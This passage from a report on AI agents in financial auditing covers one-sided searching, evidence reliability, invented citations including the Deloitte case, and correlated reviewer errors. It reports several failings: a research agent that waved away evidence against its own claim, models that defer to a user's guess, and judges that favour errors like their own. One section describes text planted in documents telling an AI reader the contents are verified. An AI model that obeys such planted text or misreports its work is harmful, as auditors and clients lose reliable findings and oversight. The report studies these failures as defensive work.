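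Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave this task to language models, with new rules and up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. They tested 11 models on 80 games each, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. For every 100 proposals that fit its current guess, each model made between 14 and 72 that contradicted it. Among Wason's 29 participants, those whose first announced rule was correct had made 179 contradicting proposals per 100 fitting ones, and the others had made only 24.

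The models found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games, and those that tested against their guesses more often tended to succeed more often. Reasoning before answering helped them find the rule but did not make their tests less one-sided. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 41 percent of games, up from 33 percent, but the number of proposals that contradicted its guess fell from 50 to 14 for every 100 that fit it.

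A test that fits a guess can still be useful. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can refute a guess that is broader than the truth, but they mostly used broad hidden rules, for which it cannot refute the guess. If the payments agent believes that every entry marked "approved" was approved in time, its guess is too broad, and it can find the error by opening such entries and comparing the dates. If it finds late approvals by one clerk and wrongly concludes that only this clerk is affected, its guess is too narrow. More of that clerk's payments will keep fitting the guess, so the agent can refute it only by checking other clerks' payments.

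### How a supplied guess steers a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) used a setting closer to an audit, in which agents search for documents and choose which to open. They built fictional collections of 19 to 29 short documents. In the main test, three documents in each collection supported the correct answer and three supported a wrong one. The agents had eight steps to search or read. In some runs, the user's message also named the wrong answer as a tentative belief and asked the agent to check it.

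The guess lowered accuracy clearly in six of the nine models that the researchers could compare. They recorded how often a document supporting the correct answer appeared in the search results and how often the agent opened one, first without the guess and then with it:

| Model | Accuracy lost, in points | Appeared in results | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 percent | 75.5 → 20.5 percent |
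| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 percent | 75.5 → 33.0 percent |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 percent | 58.0 → 25.5 percent |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 percent | 74.5 → 67.5 percent |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 percent | 75.5 → 73.7 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 percent | 75.3 → 74.4 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no clear loss | 75.5 → 75.5 percent | 73.5 → 75.0 percent |

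The two OpenAI models went wrong when they wrote their queries. When the user suggested a name, 79 percent of Luna's queries contained it, compared with 14 percent when the user made no suggestion. Qwen3-Next's searches usually returned the document that contradicted the guess, but the model didn't open it. The other three models with a clear loss mostly opened the document and still did worse. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in about 45 percent of the cases where it had opened a document contradicting that answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, like Sonnet 4.6, showed no clear loss, so not all recent models have this weakness.

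The search tool matched words, so a query that repeated the suggested name favored documents containing it. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for the guess from a habit of copying the user's words. A tool that searches by meaning might produce a smaller effect. The models may also have deferred to the user. When they stated their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by less than ten points in either direction, and the change was clear for only one model.

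The supplied guess is the more relevant case for an audit, because an audit starts from a claim by management. If an operator tells the agent to confirm that managers approved the payments, the expected answer goes into the agent's first query. The operator can avoid this by asking for each payment's approval date and payment date, without mentioning the hoped-for result.

A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, depending on the model. An agent that follows management's claims will therefore look reliable as long as those claims are true, and an operator who tests it only on well-run companies will not notice that it is following them.

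The order of the search results also mattered. Xiao and Yu showed agents the same first page of results but swapped the positions of the documents for the right and wrong answers. Putting the document for the wrong answer first made agents adopt that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, only one of the ten showed a clear order effect. The two tasks also differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to give the judge the collected documents together.

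In a third test, the researchers started agents with a record of ten search steps that led nowhere. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models also switched less often after the failed searches, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the failed work as someone else's made no clear difference. A long history of searching in one direction can itself keep an agent searching that way, so operators should start a search for contrary evidence in a fresh context.

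### Writing down what would count against the claim

The list that the auditor writes before the search should pair each finding that would count against the claim with a query that could return it. For the payments, this part of the list might look like this:

| Finding that would count against the claim | Search that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Approval came after payment | Compare the two dates for every payment |
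| The approver had also ordered the goods | Match approvers to the names on purchase orders |
| The approver lacked authority for the amount | Compare each amount with the approver's limit on that date |
| Staff split invoices to stay under a limit | Group payments by supplier and week, and look for totals above the limit |

The agent can draft the list, but it should do so before it sees any results, and someone who knows the business should add to it. The first row would have exposed the 300 late approvals in the earlier example.

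A search for contrary evidence that finds nothing also supports the claim, but only if it would probably have found something had the claim been false. Let s be the chance that the search finds contrary evidence when the claim is false, and suppose it never raises a false alarm. An empty result then multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

An empty result multiplies the odds by 5 if s is 80 percent, almost as much as three favorable threads drawn at random, but by only 1.25 if s is 20 percent. A search for late approvals in a table that has no dates has an s of zero, so its empty result leaves the odds unchanged. The operator can measure s, like any other detection rate, by running the search on records with known errors.

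This also helps the auditor decide when to stop looking. One query of a record that management does not control may be more useful than ten more queries that are unlikely to find anything.

### The search log

The search log records everything the gatherer looked for, opened, kept and discarded. In the e-mail example, it supplies the missing number by showing that the agent read ten threads and reported three.

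The program that runs the agent should write the search log, since an agent that summarizes its own search can leave things out. For each query, the log should record the exact wording, any filters, the time, and the number of results, even if it is zero. It should also show which results the agent opened, which it kept, and why it discarded the rest. The discarded documents should remain available, because "not relevant" is hard to assess without them. The log should also link each query to the item on the written list that it was meant to test, so that readers can see which items nobody searched for.

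A case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) shows why the log should include earlier attempts. A research agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro created its own test data, found that no model scored above 85 percent on them, and claimed to have refuted the hypothesis under study. In its discussion, the agent said it was plausible that its data were harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility with three arguments that did not address how hard the data were. Yet the score had reached 100 percent on an earlier, easier version of the agent's own data. Without the log, which contains this earlier result, a reader might have thought the discussion treated the objection fairly.

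Operators can also automatically check logs for one-sided searching. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) describes a prompt that has a model judge, from an agent's search history, whether the agent used more than half of its tool calls on the same incorrect answer. The prompt also includes the correct answer, which nobody has during a real audit. The model could instead count how many queries could have returned evidence against the claim. If 48 of 50 queries were for approved payments, the search was one-sided whether or not the claim is true.

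A log cannot show evidence that the agent never looked for, so the list has to be written first. Some operators may prefer to have a second system search for contrary evidence, but depending on which system they choose, it may make the same errors as the first.

### Whether instructions to be skeptical improve judgment

Telling the agent to be skeptical would be easier, but a model can respond by objecting more often without getting better at telling good payments from bad ones.

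Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates these two changes. A judge's ability to tell the cases apart is:

d′ = z(share of deviations flagged) − z(share of proper payments flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The judge's threshold for objecting is a separate quantity, and a change in the threshold alone leaves d′ as it was. Suppose 1,000 payments include 50 deviations:

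| Judge | Deviations caught | Proper payments flagged | d′ | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 2.1 | 89.5 percent |
| Objects more | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 2.1 | 80.5 percent |
| Judges better | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 2.6 | 90.0 percent |

The last two rows show the same improvement if we count only the deviations caught. The judge that merely objects more caught five more deviations but raised 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra deviation caught. That may be acceptable if a missed deviation could be a fraud, but the operator should know how many false alarms come with the extra catches.

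Models do shift their thresholds in this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that accepted or rejected recommendations, with or without a record of the work behind them. As the records became more detailed, average accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, while d′ stayed between about 2.4 and 2.7. One Qwen model rejected 58 percent of correct recommendations without a record and 96 percent when the record included a flawed verification. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. No skeptical instruction caused these shifts, but search logs may have a similar effect, leading a judge to object more simply because they give it more detail to object to.

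The threshold can also shift toward leniency. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), models that had an earlier audit and repair in their context raised fewer false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The researchers detected no gain in the models' ability to tell right from wrong. But after checking by hand the false alarms that had disappeared, they judged the shift beneficial because the models had been objecting too much.

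In their experiments on one-sided searching, Jhaveri and colleagues gave models more specific instructions than "be skeptical". They told models either to construct a test that was the opposite of the previous one in some respect, or to work out two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the average share of games solved rose from 42 to 56 percent. This was a real improvement, because a model can't find a hidden rule by objecting. Among the five models that didn't reason first, the first instruction helped slightly and the second made results slightly worse.

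Xiao and Yu instructed six models, all of which had received the wrong guess, to search for evidence against their leading answer before concluding. Accuracy rose by 40 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30 each for GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the guess had not misled. For MiniMax, it fell by 10.5 points, even though the model opened contrary documents more often. Telling the models to read at least one source for each candidate answer produced smaller gains and a larger loss for MiniMax.

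The two OpenAI models' searches returned much more contrary evidence, so better searching probably explains their gains. GLM-5 opened contrary documents about as often as before, so its gain is harder to interpret. The researchers tried these instructions only where the user's guess was wrong, so a model that had simply become more willing to reject the guess would also have scored higher. Such a model would do worse when the guess was right.

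An operator who instructs an agent to search for evidence against the expected answer should test the instruction on both true and false claims and count the errors for each separately. The instruction should name a specific search, such as comparing approval dates with payment dates, so that the operator can check the log to confirm that the agent ran it.

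## Judging whether a piece of evidence can be relied on

Even if an auditor or AI agent searches equally hard for evidence on both sides of a claim, the documents it finds will vary in quality. One may be a bank's own record, and another a form that someone filled in after the auditor asked for it. The auditor or agent has to judge how reliable each document is before counting it for or against the claim.

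### Relevance and the five attributes of reliability

Relevance is the connection between a piece of information and the question the auditor is asking. A list of approvals from January to June, however accurate, is irrelevant to a payment in December. Information can also be relevant to one question and irrelevant to a closely related one. IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2022), the earlier draft of the standard on audit evidence, gives the example of a list of payments received from customers after the year end. The list helps to show that the debts in the accounts existed, but not that the accounts include every debt.

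Reliability is the degree to which the auditor can depend on the information. The August 2026 draft lists five attributes of reliability, which the 2022 draft defined roughly as follows:

- Accuracy: the information correctly reflects what happened and when.
- Completeness: it reflects everything that happened.
- Authenticity: the stated source really produced it and had the authority to, and nobody has improperly altered it.
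- Absence of bias: it has no slant, intentional or unintentional.
- Credibility: the source is competent to produce such information and deserves trust.

According to AUASB, auditors would judge which of the listed attributes matter for each test rather than treat the list as a checklist. The draft keeps a specific requirement on the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces. The 2022 draft gave the authorization of payments as an example where both may matter. In the payments case, the agent draws its items from the ledger. If a clerk has deleted a payment from the ledger, the agent will never test that payment, even if it checks every entry. Comparing the ledger with the bank's record of outgoing money would reveal the missing payment.

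The draft requires auditors to evaluate these qualities instead of just considering them. This is a stricter requirement because an evaluation has to end in a judgment, while an auditor can consider a document's reliability by briefly thinking about it. The draft also newly requires auditors to obtain evidence about reliability, either by testing the company's controls over the information or by other procedures. An auditor who relies on the dates in the approval system would therefore need to find out who can change them. The board decided not to add specific documentation requirements to the standard, so an operator who wants a written judgment on each important document has to instruct the agent to provide one.

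### The source document and the summary

Under the draft, information becomes evidence only through audit procedures. This rule was already in the 2022 version, where the IAASB described information as the input and evidence as the output. An invoice in a folder is only information until the auditor evaluates it and uses it in a test, such as matching it to a payment.

Audit firms have questioned how much work this requires. In its comments on the 2022 draft, KPMG (2023) read the rule on relevance and reliability as a framework for auditors' thinking that would not always require audit procedures. The board wrote in that draft that the evaluation does involve procedures, though they can be as simple as comparing the interest rate on a loan with a rate published by a central bank. Even that comparison can expose an error. An agent that reads a document and finds it plausible has done a much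 weaker check, because a forged or mistaken document usually looks plausible too.

Suppose the agent opens an approval form and writes in its notes that a manager approved the payment on March 10. It is safer to treat the form as the evidence and the note as a statement about it, although it could be argued that the note is evidence too because it is the output of a procedure the agent applied to the form. Anyone who doubts the note has to open the form, and if the two disagree, the form prevails. Checking the note against the form gives the auditor a reason to trust the note, but no additional reason to believe that the manager approved the payment.

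Human auditors' working papers are also statements about documents, and partners rely on them without reopening every invoice. But a good working paper identifies each item precisely enough for a reviewer to retrieve it, and an agent's note can do the same if it gives the exact document and page. No document contains the figure of 9,640 matched payments, because it was calculated. The evidence for it is the ledger, the approval table and the exact query, since another person can rerun the query and notice that it never compares the dates.

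Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured how much goes wrong when agents turn documents into notes. They studied three open-source deep research systems, in which several agents search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, so they could trace a mistake to the agent that introduced it. They counted statements that the material did not support and faults in the citations as mistakes.

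Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of the sampled sentences and extracts. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, summaries that combined all the documents from a search had mistakes in 62 percent of sentences, and the next agent's notes had mistakes in 71 percent. Many of these were citation faults, so the statements themselves may have been true. The figures are rough because a language model did the grading, and it agreed with human annotators on only 76 percent of 50 test sentences. Still, grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

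The researchers then gave the report-writing agent raw extracts instead of another agent's notes and, separately, told it to avoid uncited information. These changes added about 5 percentage points to the share of claims that their citations supported. The gain is modest, but the first change is easy to adopt in an audit. The gatherer can write one note per document, and the judge can receive the documents themselves for anything the conclusion depends on.

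### Four items from the payments case

Suppose $18,400 left the company's account on March 12, and the agent has to establish whether an authorized manager approved the payment before then. It has a confirmation from the bank, a scanned approval form, an e-mail from the manager and its own note about the form.

| | Bank confirmation | Scanned approval form | Manager's e-mail | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
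| Content | $18,400 left the account on March 12 | Signature with the date March 10 | "Fine, go ahead," sent March 11 | Manager approved on March 10, before payment |
| Relevance | Gives the payment date, but nothing on approval | Direct | Direct if it concerns this invoice | Direct, but only through the form |
| Accuracy | The bank's own record of the transfer | The signer wrote the date and could have backdated it | The mail server recorded the time | Depends on how well the agent read the form |
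| Completeness | Covers only the accounts in the auditor's request | May lack a page or a second signature | Earlier messages may change its meaning | Omits whatever the agent thought unimportant |
| Authenticity | Strong if the bank replied directly to the auditor | Someone could have pasted in the signature | Stronger from the server than from a forwarded copy | The log shows that the agent wrote it |
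| Absence of bias | The bank has no obvious stake | Staff want to show that they followed the rules | The manager wrote it before the audit | The agent's plan may favor finding an approval |
| Credibility | The bank is in a position to know | Depends on the signer's authority | Depends on the manager's authority | Depends on the agent's error rate in tests |

The bank confirmation is the most reliable of the four, but it gives only one of the two dates. The form is direct evidence of approval, but its date is its weakest part. The e-mail may be better evidence of the timing if the rest of the thread identifies the invoice. An e-mail from the same manager months later, assuring the auditor that the approval was on time, would be much weaker because the manager would then have a reason to say so.

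The agent has two pieces of evidence for the approval, the form and the e-mail. If it also counts its own note on the form, it counts the form twice. This can easily happen in a long search, when the form has dropped out of the agent's context and the note remains.

The note's credibility is also hard to assess by inspection. According to IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), some of the AI tools that audit firms have started to use are "black-box" systems, so it is difficult to understand how they arrive at their output. The operator can instead measure how often the agent misreads forms whose contents are already known.

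### Invented and misattributed citations

An auditing agent may also need sources from outside the company, such as laws, court decisions or market data. It may cite a source that does not exist, or one that exists but does not support the statement. Someone can discover the first problem by trying to open the source, but has to read it to discover the second.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Some of these addresses may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3 to 13 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which cited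 an average of 113 addresses per question, had the highest share. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5 percent, so long reports do not have to be this unreliable.

Misattribution is much more common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. They then retrieved the cited pages and used a judge model to compare each page with the claim it was cited for. For the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases.

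The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers applied a single citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and scored uncertain cases as failures. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may cite more carefully. Even so, a reader who clicks on a few links and finds relevant pages has learned little about whether the claims are true.

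The same study varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links remained valid and relevant. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Longer searches may also lead models to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. In either case, an operator who tells an agent to search more should expect its citations to need more checking.

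Invented references also get past human reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of scientific papers gained almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

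That last study also found that the invented references are spread thinly over many papers, which makes spot checks ineffective. If 2 of a report's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up 5 at random has only a 24 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking whether a source exists is simple enough for a program to do it for all 40.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

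A case from 2025 shows how such errors reach a client and how people find them. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the rules and the computer system that automatically penalize jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report* describes the work as an "independent assurance review". The department paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) and published the 237-page report in July 2025.

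Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report attributed a book to a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside the professor's field. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Rudge counted up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

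Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. In October, the department published a revised version with the invented material removed and a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. Deloitte did not respond when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors (Associated Press story in Newsday, 2025). In November, Fortune (2025) reported a similar case involving a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

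Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department also said the substance was unchanged. That may be true, since much of the review concerned a computer system that Deloitte could examine directly. But if the findings are just as well supported without the references, the references never supported them. Rudge made a similar point by calling the citations "tokens of legitimacy". The invented quotation is harder to dismiss, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law, and the quotation misstated the law.

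Rudge caught the first error because Rudge knew a colleague's work. Searching a library catalog would also have exposed the nonexistent book, and searching the judgment's text would have exposed the false quotation. Neither check requires expertise in welfare law.

### Sources that share one origin

Real documents can still mislead an agent if it mistakes copies for separate sources. Suppose the approval system, a monthly report to the finance director and a spreadsheet from the accounts department all give March 10 as the approval date. The dates in the report and the spreadsheet both came from the approval system, so if a clerk entered the wrong date there, all three are wrong.

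To see how much this matters, suppose that a source indicates timely approval with probability 0.9 if the approval was on time and 0.3 if it was late. Three independent sources that all indicate timely approval multiply the odds by (0.9 ÷ 0.3)³, or 27, which raises even odds to a probability of 96 percent. Three copies of one record multiply the odds only by 3, for a probability of 75 percent. If c is the chance that the sources are copies, their agreement multiplies the odds by:

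[0.9c + 0.9³(1 − c)] ÷ [0.3c + 0.3³(1 − c)]

If there is a 10 percent chance that the sources are copies, the multiplier falls from 27 to about 14. At 50 percent, it falls to 5. A small doubt about independence therefore removes much of the value of agreement, and the agent may gain more by tracing where the three sources got the date than by finding a fourth source.

Documents copied from the same source often share a spelling mistake, an oddly rounded figure or a gap in the same month. These signs are less useful when AI has written the documents, because two AI summaries of one web page can differ in every sentence. The agent should therefore record where each source got its information and count those origins.

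### Altered documents and text aimed at the AI reader

The current ISA 200 allows auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. The board proposes to remove that wording, although, according to AUASB, auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every record. The change is timely because image and text generators have made it easy to produce a convincing invoice or change the date on a scanned form. Careful readers can no longer count on finding signs of forgery such as mismatched fonts or clumsy wording.

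An agent may be less able than a human reader to notice the signs that remain. If the operator's software converts scans to text before the agent sees them, the agent can't tell a pasted signature from a real one. The 2022 draft advises auditors to stay alert when information arrives in an unexpected form, and an operator can program that check. A form deserves a closer look if it exists only as an image when all the others came from the approval system. So does a file created after the auditor asked for it.

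Many alterations can be detected only because the document conflicts with another record. A forger who changes the approval date on a form may not be able to change the time in the mail server's log, the entry in the supplier's books or the list of who was on leave that day. The agent should compare a suspicious document with records that its author could not edit.

The audited party can also write text for the AI reader. A document might contain a sentence telling any AI system that someone has already verified the contents, perhaps where people are unlikely to see it. The planted code comments in the security test by Khullar and colleagues worked on the same principle. The planted statement can also mislead the judge, because the agent that opens the document may copy it into its notes and pass it on as a finding.

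Planted text can cause a difference between what a person sees on the page and what the software extracts from the file. It may also show in the search log, for example if the agent stops checking a group of payments immediately after opening one document. The program can label documents as material to examine, not instructions to follow, but models sometimes follow instructions in them anyway. An instruction to an AI system has no ordinary business purpose in an invoice. If the agent finds one, it should report it to a person as a possible attempt to deceive the auditor, and the auditor should reconsider how far to trust everything else from the same source.

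### Checks on where the evidence came from

Every item in the file needs a stable identifier that leads another person to the same document, such as a payment number, an e-mail's message ID or a court's official case number. The program should also store a copy of the document and a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the document after the agent has read it, the hash will no longer match, but it cannot reveal earlier changes.

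A program can check whether cited sources exist. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from between 4.9 and 16 percent to below 1 percent, although by another count in the study, 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's addresses were still probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in some cases over 14 rounds. Because a model may not act on the tool's warnings, the surrounding program should block any answer that contains a dead reference. It should also compare the title and author with those in the citation, because a working address can lead to a different document.

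A program can also easily check quotations by searching the stored document for the exact words, ignoring spacing and line breaks, and rejecting any quotation it cannot find. This check would have caught the invented passage from the Australian judgment, but it does not catch a real quotation that misleads. In two of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 3.8 and 6.4 percent of the extracts had lost needed context. A manager's "go ahead", for instance, might belong to a sentence that begins "once the goods arrive". Someone therefore has to read the text around any quotation that matters to the conclusion.

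An auditor can test whether a document is authentic by retrieving it from a second source. The auditor can get an e-mail from the mail server as well as from the employee who forwarded it, or compare the company's copy of an invoice with the supplier's. The second source must hold a record that did not come from the first, so downloading the same scan from another folder does not test authenticity.

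Confirmation from outside the audited organization is often the most persuasive check, because management has less control over the answer. According to the 2022 draft, it may be more persuasive than asking people inside the company. To confirm a bank transfer described in a letter, the auditor should find the bank's contact details independently and receive the reply directly, since a company that handles the correspondence can alter it. It also helps to ask the bank for the amount and date of the transfer, rather than to confirm the figures in the letter, because a busy clerk may agree without looking.

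The bank can confirm when the money left, and the supplier can confirm what it invoiced, but only the company's own records show whether a manager gave approval in time. To check the approval, the auditor has to test the system that records it by finding out who can change an approval date, checking whether the system keeps the old date when someone does, and looking for changes made after March 12.

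## Choosing a reviewer whose errors differ from the gatherer's

Second sources and original records can settle whether a document is genuine and what it shows. Deciding whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim still takes judgment, which an operator can have a reviewer check. But if the reviewer shares the payments agent's belief that the status "approved" proves approval before payment, the reviewer will pass the same late approvals. The value of a review therefore depends on whether the reviewer and the gatherer make mistakes on different cases.

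Suppose an agent audits 100 false claims and wrongly passes 10 of them. If the operator tested two reviewers separately on all 100 claims, each would catch 80. The first reviewer's misses are unrelated to the agent's, so it would let through about 2 of the 10 claims the agent wrongly passed. The second tends to miss the same claims as the agent and would let through 7.

Researchers call errors that fall on the same cases correlated errors. One measure of them, error consistency, takes the share of cases on which two systems are both right or both wrong and compares it with the share that chance would produce:

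error consistency = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

The agent is right on 90 claims and each reviewer on 80, so the expected share of claims on which the agent and a reviewer are both right or both wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent. The independent reviewer matches this and scores 0. The other reviewer and the agent are both right on 77 claims and both wrong on 7, or 84 percent in total, so that reviewer scores (0.84 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or 0.38. Two systems that erred on exactly the same cases would score 1.

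### Five degrees of separation

An operator can put more or less distance between the gatherer and the reviewer:

| Reviewer | What the change removes | What can remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a fresh context | The earlier conversation and its cue of authorship | Every blind spot from training | A second reading of the evidence |
| Same model with a different brief | The gatherer's plan and wording | Most blind spots from training | Writing the brief and testing it |
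| Another model from the same maker | Errors peculiar to one model | Effects of shared data and training methods | Often a weaker or more expensive model |
| Model from another maker | Some effects of one maker's data and methods | Errors that most models share | A second supplier that sees confidential records |
| Fixed rule or calculation | The model's judgment at that step | Mistakes in the rule or in the data | Someone has to write the rule, and it covers only what they foresaw |

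### The same model again

Khullar and colleagues traced self-attribution bias to where the work appears in the conversation, so a fresh context removes most of it. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged answers in a fresh context that did not reveal who had written them. On average, the models still accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers.

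Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five. Some judges are lenient in general, and some errors are easy for anyone to accept, so the researchers controlled for both. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that would otherwise accept an error half the time would accept it 70 to 90 percent of the time if the error were its own.

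Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one in 79 percent of cases. Larger models that read ledgers may do better than small ones that read scans, but an agent that misunderstands what "approved" means will probably misunderstand it in a new session too.

A different brief can help if it changes the question. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer. A fresh session then recorded that detail without seeing either answer, and the original answer was kept or overturned based on that record. This caught 24 percent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12 percent of the right ones, so it does more good than harm only where errors are common. If a reviewer had accepted 950 proper payments and 50 improper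 ones, the same rates would catch 12 improper payments and wrongly overturn about 115 proper ones. For payments, the brief can be more exact. The reviewer can report the approval date and the payment date, and a program can compare them.

Giving one model several roles seems to add less. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested this on 300 real claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence. A small Qwen model judged 186 claims correctly on its own. When it judged each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, its majority verdict was correct for 196.

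The researchers then had the same model fill the roles of what they call a Tribunal. An advocate and a challenger proposed quotations for and against each claim. An auditor judged what each quotation showed, without knowing what it was meant to show, and a program derived the verdict from the quotations that passed. The Tribunal was right on only 164 claims, largely because it reached no verdict on 132, and it cost about as much as the five votes. When the researchers let it overrule the single judge wherever it reached a verdict, the combination was right on 195. The Tribunal's verdicts had an error consistency of 0.65 with the single judge's, well above the 0.38 of the poor reviewer in the example.

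### A different model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of solvers and checkers from 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself, slightly larger when it checked a related model, and largest when it checked a model from another family. Checkers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more alike.

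Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. An operator can apply this by breaking a broad judgment into steps that are easy to check.

However, using a different model as the reviewer does not make its errors independent of the gatherer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent against an expected 13 percent. Misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this agreement.

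With other factors held constant, having the same maker raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Most of the agreement therefore remains when an operator picks a reviewer from a different maker. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of inaccurate ones, even when their makers differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models after adjusting for chance agreement. In a second experiment, nine models marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of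 Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent, compared with 41 percent for the small Qwen model).

Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 in the main test. The number of independent votes that k judges with an average correlation r are worth is:

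effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In the example with 100 false claims, the correlation between the second reviewer's errors and the agent's is 0.42, which is close to this, so a reviewer that misses 7 of 10 errors is not an extreme case. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable interpretations.

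*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, from a task closer to auditing. It had models check agents' work against lists of criteria. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all the errors that either model made, the independent reviewer in the example overlaps with the agent by 7 percent and the other reviewer does by 30 percent. The overlap between these models would fall between those two figures, although the measure also depends on how often each model errs. GPT-5.4 was the strict one on coding tasks and Claude was on research tasks, so an operator can't label one model as strict for every task.

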